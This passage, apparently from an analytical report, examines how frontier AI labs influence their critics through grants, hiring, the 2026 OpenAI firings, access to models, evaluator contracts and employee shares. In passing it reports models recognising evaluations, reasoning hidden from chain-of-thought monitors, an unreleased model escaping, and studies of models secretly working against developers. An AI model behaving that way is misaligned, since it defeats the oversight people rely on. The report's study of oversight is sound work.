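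The three safety programmes total roughly $55 million, including contributions from governments and charities. That is less than half of what the Council for Tobacco Research said it had given out by 1986, when a dollar bought much more, so the choice of topics may matter more than the sums. OpenAI wrote about the control problem in its call for Fast Grants, saying "we think it is solvable with a concerted effort". One of its favoured topics was weak-to-strong generalisation, which concerns how people can supervise a model more capable than they are. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* recalls that OpenAI's own team had published its first results on a method for this in the same month as the call. A funder may reasonably back an approach it believes in, but a researcher who suspected that the problem has no solution, which is the conclusion that would hurt a lab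 most, would have found little to apply for.

### A shared job market

Labs also support critics by hiring them. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models. Some lab employees, though, report having little more access than academics do. Competition to enter the field is intense, and applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years.

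People move between labs and their critics in both directions. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe their careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, before he joined OpenAI. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton went the other way, from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that he now runs.

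An outside critic who may later apply to a lab has a reason to be careful now, even if nobody threatens her. She might leave out a harsh sentence or choose a project less awkward for the lab. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and doing so would be difficult because a writer who softens a sentence in her first draft leaves no record of the change.

The labs do not seem to hold every kind of bad news against a candidate, though. Balesni was among the first people to notice that models had begun to recognise when someone was evaluating them. That finding undermines the tests that labs use to reassure themselves and the public, but OpenAI still hired him. Experience of finding faults is a good qualification for a safety team, while a history of arguing that the lab should shut down presumably is not. An ambitious critic therefore has a reason to prefer faults that a lab could fix.

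Labs depend on researchers too. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public pressure on the labs has achieved a lot for modest effort. One reason he gives is that the companies fear their staff will decide they are the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep people. If he is right, scarce skills protect critics as well as bringing them tempting job offers, though the protection mainly covers critics a lab would like to employ.

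A lab can also try to buy a whole organisation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) passes on a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. In November 2026 it became one of four outside assessors of OpenAI's safety work.

Once researchers join a lab, they need its permission to publish. One former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to pass review. He is a single anonymous source, but outsiders would find it hard to detect the effect he describes, because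 the projects researchers avoid leave no papers to count.

### Bias without dishonesty

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, explain how industrial selection can bias a whole field while everyone in it stays honest. This requires only that researchers use different methods and that the field rewards merit. When a company funds researchers whose methods it favours, they publish more papers. Universities hire and promote productive researchers, so those methods spread.

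Holman and Bruner's medical case concerns drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the 1980s many doctors gave them to heart attack survivors, assuming that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. A researcher who counted irregular beats would find that the drugs worked, but measuring their effect on deaths required a larger and longer trial. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which counted deaths, showed that more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. A drug company that had paid for studies of heartbeats did not need anyone to lie to get a favorable result, because the drugs did reduce irregular beats.

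Suppose 100 researchers test AI models and each publishes one paper a year. Fifty use a method that finds a problem 30 per cent of the time, and the other 50 use one that finds a problem 10 per cent of the time. The first group reports problems in 15 papers and the second in five, which is 20 per cent of all the papers. A lab then gives the second group enough money to triple its output. That group now reports problems in 15 of its 150 papers, and the first group still reports them in 15 of its 50, so the share of papers that report a problem falls from 20 per cent to 15 per cent.

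Hiring on merit makes the effect larger. Suppose universities fill the next 100 posts in proportion to how much each group published, so the first group gets 25 posts and the second gets 75. If the lab keeps tripling the second group's output, the first group's share falls to 12 per cent.

| | Papers using the 30% method | Papers using the 10% method | Papers reporting a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
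| No lab money | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20% |
| Lab triples the second group's output | 50 | 150 | 30 | 15% |
| After the next round of hiring | 25 | 225 | 30 | 12% |

The number of papers that report a problem rises from 20 to 30, so the lab could truthfully say that its money had helped researchers find more problems. Checking individual papers for errors or dishonesty would reveal nothing. A reader who sorted the papers by method would see the cause at once, because each method still finds problems as often as before. (The example does not show which method is better. Some of what the first group finds could be false alarms.)

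Holman and Bruner add that independent funding, the obvious remedy, can make the bias worse unless it comes with other restrictions. This could happen, for example, if an independent funder looks for strong publication records and finds them among researchers the company has already made productive.

Frontier labs probably select researchers more strongly through hiring than through grants. A lab gives the researchers it hires a high salary, plenty of computing power and early access to its models, so they may get far more done than equally able people outside. Nobody has yet sorted AI safety research by method and funder to see whether this has changed what the field reports. Selection can also happen through departures. If the most worried employees leave a safety team, the average level of concern within it falls even though nobody has changed their mind.

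### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang, who all worked on safety. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Balesni and Korbak had helped to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack.

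The background was a dispute over chain of thought, the notes a reasoning model writes as it works through a problem. People can read these notes and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't do. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak were lead authors on a paper urging companies to preserve this form of monitoring, and Wang was a co-author.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026, some AI company employees discussed building models that would reason longer but write down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including the company's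 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it and removed company secrets before sending him the text.

METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the records of the Hugging Face attack. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Korbak messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

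On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI started a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers, among others, to come in and unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI fired the three in simultaneous meetings.

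By the researchers' account, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put none in writing. Korbak, whose job was to communicate with METR, says he heard that the problem was how he had done so. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had received the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking the Astra story or giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents.

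In a statement published on 9 October and reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps employment matters private. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also said the three had broken its rules more than once and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which leaves open whether it objected to how she had used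 it.

Neither side disputes the leak investigation, the use of Signal or Wang's access to the executive's email. OpenAI says it valued the three researchers' willingness to challenge ideas and "strongly" agrees with their letter's recommendations to admit outside auditors, preserve monitoring and let staff talk openly with other safety researchers.

The researchers say OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way, and that they followed the norms of the time. OpenAI calls its policies clear but has not said publicly which ones the researchers broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source either, and Greenblatt denies that it was him. Because the messages disappeared, neither side can produce the deleted text to support its account.

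Even a full list of violations would not show whether OpenAI would have fired a less critical employee for the same conduct. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, a rule against them would give a company grounds to dismiss many employees, and we would learn more from whom it dismissed than from the rule.

OpenAI had previously fired two researchers over alleged leaks, in April 2024. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recalls that one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz finds it credible that Aschenbrenner lost his job for taking security concerns to the board. He notes that OpenAI made itself look worse by telling Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, and he suspects this may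 have affected how it handled the new case. He also accepts that OpenAI may have good reasons that it cannot easily share.

The firings can discourage other employees even if OpenAI's reasons were good. Employees who do not know what three colleagues were fired for may avoid anything similar, including conversations with auditors that the rules allow. Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

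On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it had fired them for it. They set a 13 November deadline for answers to 11 sets of questions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Those employees were free to object, but it did not help much, and executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

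The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow what outside auditors could do. OpenAI kept working with METR, and in mid-November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, another organisation that studies AI models. The fear of narrower access was better founded, at least for conversations with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But Wang had already said, in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, that she feared staff would be too afraid to tell auditors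 what was really going on, and a rule that brings their employer into the conversation is unlikely to reassure them.

### What employees say in public

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Wang, who had coined the term "pacing", later counted 1,386 signatures, including her own. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of frontier lab employees. The signatories included 394 people at OpenAI.

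Lab employees signed the letter before Amodei and Altman took up the idea in September, so they could not be sure how their employers would react. That makes the letter good evidence that many of them felt free to disagree with the pace of their own industry. But it asked the US government to slow the whole industry, which is safer for an employee than asking her own company to stop. Signing alongside more than a thousand others also made it safer.

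Individual employees have been blunter. While he worked at OpenAI, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans, much as Hubinger has done at Anthropic. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy to be allowed to say so. He was also one of the more outspoken people at the company about the difficulty of monitoring Astra. OpenAI evidently tolerated a good deal of this criticism, and the later firings do not prove otherwise, because their cause is still in dispute. But they do make the example less encouraging to employees considering similar posts. Soon after the firings, Mowshowitz noted that people still at OpenAI had not commented on them.

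Other critics waited until they left to speak publicly. Scripps News reported two such resignations in one week of February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote a New York Times essay about its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationship troubles, and that an advertising business built on those conversations could give the company a reason to manipulate them. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it had become difficult to make sure the organisation's principles guided its actions. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. People who resign may give up shares they have not yet received, which makes their warnings more believable, but the lab loses a critic who could have objected to its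 next decision from the inside.

Company scientists in tobacco and oil rarely spoke in public like this while they were still employed. Jeffrey Wigand, the best known of the tobacco whistleblowers, went public after the cigarette company Brown & Williamson had fired him as its head of research. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming in the 1970s and 1980s, but most people heard about the forecasts decades later, when journalists obtained the documents. Staff at AI labs are much freer to speak, partly because a researcher who warns of extinction is repeating, more bluntly, what her chief executive has already said. Her position would be closer to a tobacco scientist's if she described how her own lab had failed to monitor a particular model, and far fewer current employees have done that in public.

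## Control over access to the models

An OpenAI engineer who suspects that the company is monitoring a new model badly may be able to check the logs. A professor with the same suspicion can't, even with a charity's grant, because only OpenAI has the logs. A critic can look for another funder if a lab refuses to fund her, but nobody else can give her access to the lab's unreleased models. Control over access therefore probably gives labs more power over outside critics than their grants do.

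The older sponsors had less control over what their critics could study. In the early 1950s, the scientists who painted cigarette tar on mice could buy their cigarettes in a shop. Charles Keeling didn't need an oil company's permission when he began measuring carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii in 1958. The companies' secret research would have helped these scientists, but they could gather evidence of the harm without it.

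### What each kind of access allows

Anyone with an account can test whether a released model makes things up, treats some groups of people worse than others or gives dangerous instructions, and can publish what it wrote. But these tests cover the model together with the filters around it. If a tester asks how to grow a dangerous virus and gets a refusal, they can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or a filter blocked the answer. The company may also change the model before anyone can repeat the test.

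Labs lift some of these limits for researchers they choose. They may turn off the filters, show the model's full chain of thought, or let researchers train the model further to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. The researchers can then find out what the model would do for someone who got past the safeguards, and whether its chain of thought contains a plan that its answers conceal.

Neither kind of access covers a model the lab hasn't released. To test one, a critic needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in its training. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and that before releasing GPT-5 it arranged tests of deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. Early tests can reveal a fault while the lab still has time to fix it. With several checkpoints, a tester can also find out when in training an unwanted behavior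 appeared.

Labs use their newest models internally before selling them, so a model can do damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 because an unreleased model escaped. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, so that it could assess the risk from agents working inside the companies.

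Internal records are the hardest thing for an outsider to replace. They include training data, logs of what agents did, incident reports and staff surveys. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company supplied existing internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. A critic can learn from such material what a company knew and whether it did what it claimed, which testing the model will not show.

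In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was true on Anthropic's best estimate, but readers of the public report alone could not tell how close that estimate was to two.

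Even an evaluator working on site depends on the lab to hand over everything relevant. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on site. They eventually spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps.

### What open-weight models change

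A critic who downloads an open-weight model needs nobody's permission to test it. She can remove its filters, retrain it, and study its internal activity as it runs. She has no account for the developer to ban, and the developer need not know about her tests. Because her copy never changes, other researchers can repeat her experiment years later.

Downloading an open-weight model usually doesn't give a critic the training data or any record of how the developer's own staff used the model. Studying it also reveals little about a rival's closed model. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier. A critic who works only on them can develop test methods, but can't determine whether a particular lab's next model is safe.

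Open weights may also distort the public record. If researchers can examine some companies' models thoroughly and others' only through a chat window, they will probably publish more faults in the open ones. Readers who count published faults might conclude that the most open developers make the worst models. Releasing the weights of every frontier model would be a drastic way to help critics, because criminals can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model as easily as researchers can.

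### Permission to test a product already on sale

Seed companies once had similar power over their critics. Anyone who bought genetically modified seed had to accept a licence that barred research the company had not approved. In February 2009, 26 university scientists who studied the insects that feed on corn told the US Environmental Protection Agency that these licences left no legal way to do truly independent research on many important questions about the crops. The scientists kept their names out of the public record because nearly all of them needed the companies' cooperation for their work.

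The scientists' anonymity is the closest parallel to the position of AI evaluators. Their fear of a seed company didn't depend on taking its money. Seed companies later gave university scientists wider permission to study seed already on sale, but kept control of varieties still in development.

AI companies' terms of use resemble the old seed licences, but the companies can also enforce them by monitoring users and closing their accounts. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* describes a 2024 open letter signed by more than 200 researchers. The signatories complained that companies applied rules against misuse so broadly that researchers feared bans or legal action for testing a model without approval. OpenAI had recently described the New York Times' attempts to find copyright problems in ChatGPT as "hacking".

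The signatories wanted a safe harbour, a promise that protects people who test responsibly. Under the accompanying proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), companies would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts over research done in good faith and under agreed rules for disclosing faults. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies, or hear appeals.

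Longpre and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, borrowing from computer security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report flaws in their software. They proposed that researchers file reports in a standard form, that companies run programmes to receive them, and that a coordinating centre send each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw.

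A safe harbour requires a lab to reveal little secret information, because it applies to products the lab already sells. For the same reason, it doesn't help anyone who wants to examine an unreleased model or an internal log.

AI labs' internal records about their models are comparable to drug-trial data, which companies seldom share. From 2009 Cochrane reviewers pressed Roche for the full internal reports on its trials of Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had stockpiled. After Roche handed them over in 2013, the reviewers found no good evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital. Drug regulators keep their own record of companies' trials, but outsiders can see most of what AI labs record about their models only if the labs agree to give them access.

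### The terms of 2026

In September 2026, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But the Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report in which two people familiar with the private talks said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

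The table compares the later terms with those of a pilot in which METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA reported the terms of Anthropic's three tiers and, a week later, those of the pilot. OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The labs chose the evaluators in every case.

| Arrangement | Scope and access | Can the lab stop publication? | What the lab may redact | What the evaluator may say about redactions |
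|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Agent monitoring; internal code, documents and some technical staff | The full 61-page report stayed private by agreement, and the public got a broad summary | Sensitive information | Could not disclose them independently |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Yes | Covered by its power of approval | No right reported |
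| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | No | Some redactions | May challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No | Narrowly defined information | May question them publicly without revealing the content |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | No general veto, but a special rule covers what staff say | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | May explain how they affect the conclusions |
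| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); a test of monitoring, agreed in outline | No general veto reported | Confidential information | May disclose major ones, under OpenAI's stated practice |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | No general veto reported | Confidential information | As for METR |
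| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | No general veto reported | Confidential information | As for METR |

Anthropic's third tier gives evaluators the most access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. METR promised its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. But the first tier comes close to the arrangement Amodei had argued against, because SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it reserves this right with new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship. Anthropic also has an agreement in progress with Faculty, part of Accenture, and will pay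 Faculty for the work.

OpenAI's November agreements improve on its summer pilot in at least one respect. In the pilot, METR and Redwood could not say independently what OpenAI had removed from their summary. Apollo can now explain how any redaction weakens its conclusions or makes them harder to judge. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess.

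Apollo's terms are stricter about conversations with staff. As Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal affected its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors. It also means OpenAI learns what an employee has said before the public does, and in a small team it might guess who said it.

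### Objections to OpenAI's terms

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four new assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She complained that this is nothing like being an employee. Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired in October, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

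Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team. It can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and Transluce sees only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less expansive than the one METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI contests.)

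OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners, but he too concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* supports that reading, reporting that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

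A narrow scope can be useful, because a small team may find more by searching one training run thoroughly than by searching across a whole company. METR can also set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the run it examines. The objection to a narrow scope is stronger when the lab chooses what METR examines. METR's first assessment would not cover a problem in a smaller run or in a model already in use inside OpenAI.

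Anthropic's wider access creates the opposite problem, which is too much material to review. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He said that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. The Hugging Face investigators had already faced so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators who have full access but can read only a small part of the material may still need the lab to tell them where to look.

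### The trade-secret argument

The labs have reasons for secrecy unrelated to hiding dangers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of the company's training and computing power. Evaluators are supposed to solve this by reading the evidence in private and publishing their conclusions. The labs also fear that an evaluator who has worked inside one company will take its methods to a rival. This is plausible, given how often people move between evaluators and labs.

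Labs can protect themselves without removing anything from a report. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood's researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. Reuters reported that the companies had also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. But an engineer will probably say less about her employer with a company escort in the room, and in October METR asked labs to allow private staff interviews. A ban on working at two labs at once would also make it harder for an evaluator to compare them, which few outsiders can do now.

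Decisions about access are difficult when a trade secret is also evidence that an evaluator needs. Anthropic withholds its model architecture (the design of the network) from METR. A company has a commercial reason to guard a design that makes its models cheaper or better. But the design can also determine how much of a model's reasoning people can read, which was the subject of the argument about OpenAI's Astra. An evaluator who can't see the architecture can test whether a model's written reasoning matches what it does, but may not be able to tell whether the model does much of its reasoning without writing it down.

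Deciding what counts as a secret is harder when the company that owns it decides. An evaluator's right to contest redactions in public may therefore protect readers more than a narrow definition of what a lab can redact. If evaluators have that right, a lab that removes an embarrassing paragraph by calling it intellectual property risks a public complaint from the evaluator, who can't reveal the paragraph but can say that it matters.

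This safeguard works only if readers also know about the evidence left out of the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the Anthropic report under review contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic wanted comment. Yet the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including its own test suites and a staff survey, so readers could have learned almost nothing about how much was missing by counting redactions. METR did not review whether leaving that material out was appropriate.

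### Whether evaluators hold back

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood gave unusually direct evidence of this after investigating the Hugging Face attack. They said they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

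METR takes no payment for this kind of work, although labs give it free use of their models, so a rule against taking the labs' money would not have removed the pressure. METR and Redwood were worried about whether any outside evaluator would be given access next time, and that worry gives an honest evaluator a public-spirited reason to soften its wording.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the widest access of any evaluator. This counts against the simplest fear, that a lab will shut out anyone who finds fault with it. But one case doesn't prove that evaluators can criticise a lab without losing access,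 and METR is so well known that excluding it would have looked bad.

SecureBio is in a weaker position. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after SecureBio finishes reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic will therefore decide after it knows what SecureBio found. If it offers better terms to its harshest reviewers as readily as to its gentlest, the tiers of access will work as a probation period. But a new evaluator can't be sure of that while writing its review, and it has little public reputation to protect it.

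More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a separate letter in September 2026 that set out minimum conditions for evaluations. They asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation is hard to write into a contract, because a lab can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason.

### The arithmetic of selective publication

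A right to stop publication can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw. An evaluation finds the flaw in 70 per cent of those and wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of the rest. Nobody knows the real figures.

If each model gets one evaluation, 60 of the flawed models receive a clean report (30 per cent of 200), as do 760 of the sound ones (95 per cent of 800). The chance that a model with a clean report has a serious flaw is therefore

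60 ÷ (60 + 760) = 7 per cent.

Before the report, the chance was 20 per cent, so the clean result is worth quite a lot.

Now suppose a lab commissions three independent evaluations of each model and publishes one clean report whenever it has one. A flawed model escapes unless all three evaluations catch it, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3 per cent of the time. The other 65.7 per cent, or about 131 of the 200, get a published clean report. Almost all of the 800 sound models do too, because three false alarms in a row are very rare. The chance of a flaw is now

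131 ÷ (131 + 800) = 14 per cent.

The reader sees the same document in both cases, but the chance that it is wrong has doubled.

| What happened | Flawed models with this result | Sound models with this result | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation, published and clean | 60 | 760 | 7% |
| Three evaluations, all published and all clean | 5 | 686 | 0.8% |
| Three evaluations, only a clean one published | 131 | 800 | 14% |
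| Ten evaluations, only a clean one published | 194 | 800 | 19.5% |
| One evaluation that finds 30% of flaws, published and clean | 140 | 760 | 16% |

A lab with ten evaluations to choose from could find a clean report for almost any model, so the reader would learn almost nothing from it. The hidden results could also be alarming. A reader who saw that two of the three evaluations had found a flaw would put the chance of a real flaw at 94 per cent.

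The calculation assumes that the evaluations fail independently. Evaluators who use the same methods may all miss the same flaw. Three evaluations would then give a lab less choice of results than three independent ones, and publishing them all would reassure readers less. There is no evidence that any frontier lab has commissioned several evaluations and published only the good one, but some have had contracts that let them suppress unwelcome findings. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent, and Anthropic's first tier requires approval for publication.

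In the last row of the table, the lab suppresses nothing, but the evaluator has so little access that she finds only 30 per cent of flaws. If her report is clean, the chance of a flaw is still 16 per cent, slightly higher than for a clean report picked from three good evaluations. A lab that gives up its veto but narrows the scope of the evaluation can therefore get an equally uninformative report.

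A veto is much less useful to a lab when outsiders know that an evaluation took place. If a lab is known to publish clean reports and withhold the others, readers can infer from a missing report that the model has a 78 per cent chance of being flawed (140 flawed models against 40 false alarms). OpenAI named its four assessors before most of the work began, and Apollo has said publicly that it will write two reports, so people will ask about the other if only one appears.

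## Employee shares and donations made from them

METR takes no payment for evaluating labs, yet in the autumn of 2026 a critic accused it of depending on Anthropic's share price because one of its donors had invested in the company. Lab employees have a more direct stake, since they receive much of their pay in shares and can lose some of those shares if they leave or the lab dismisses them. An employee may therefore keep quiet about her own lab to protect her shares. Separately, an outside group whose donors own shares in a lab may soften its criticism of that lab, even if the lab has never paid it.

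### What an employee stands to lose

Labs promise new employees shares and hand them over in stages, which is called vesting. An employee who leaves normally keeps the shares that have vested and loses the rest. At a private company even vested shares can be hard to sell, because the company arranges most sales in rounds and may decide who takes part. A critic also risks a lawsuit if the lab believes she revealed trade secrets or broke a confidentiality agreement. The legal bills alone could frighten someone whose savings are mostly in shares she can't sell.

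Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined equity of about 5,300 Anthropic employees at $232 billion, or $44 million each on average. That average is misleading because the shares are unevenly distributed. The seven co-founders own about 1.7 billion shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth $141 billion at the $83 share price when the company listed in November 2026. If the $232 billion includes the founders' shares, the other employees average about $17 million each, and recent recruits presumably hold far less.

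Suppose an engineer joined a lab two years ago, and the shares it promised her are now worth $8 million. They vest evenly over four years, so she owns half of them. Assume the share price stays the same, and ignore tax and anything she might earn elsewhere.

| What happens | Shares she keeps | Shares she loses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays for two more years | $8 million | None |
| She resigns today, or the lab dismisses her | $4 million | $4 million |
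| She leaves today, and the lab also cancels her vested shares | None | $8 million |

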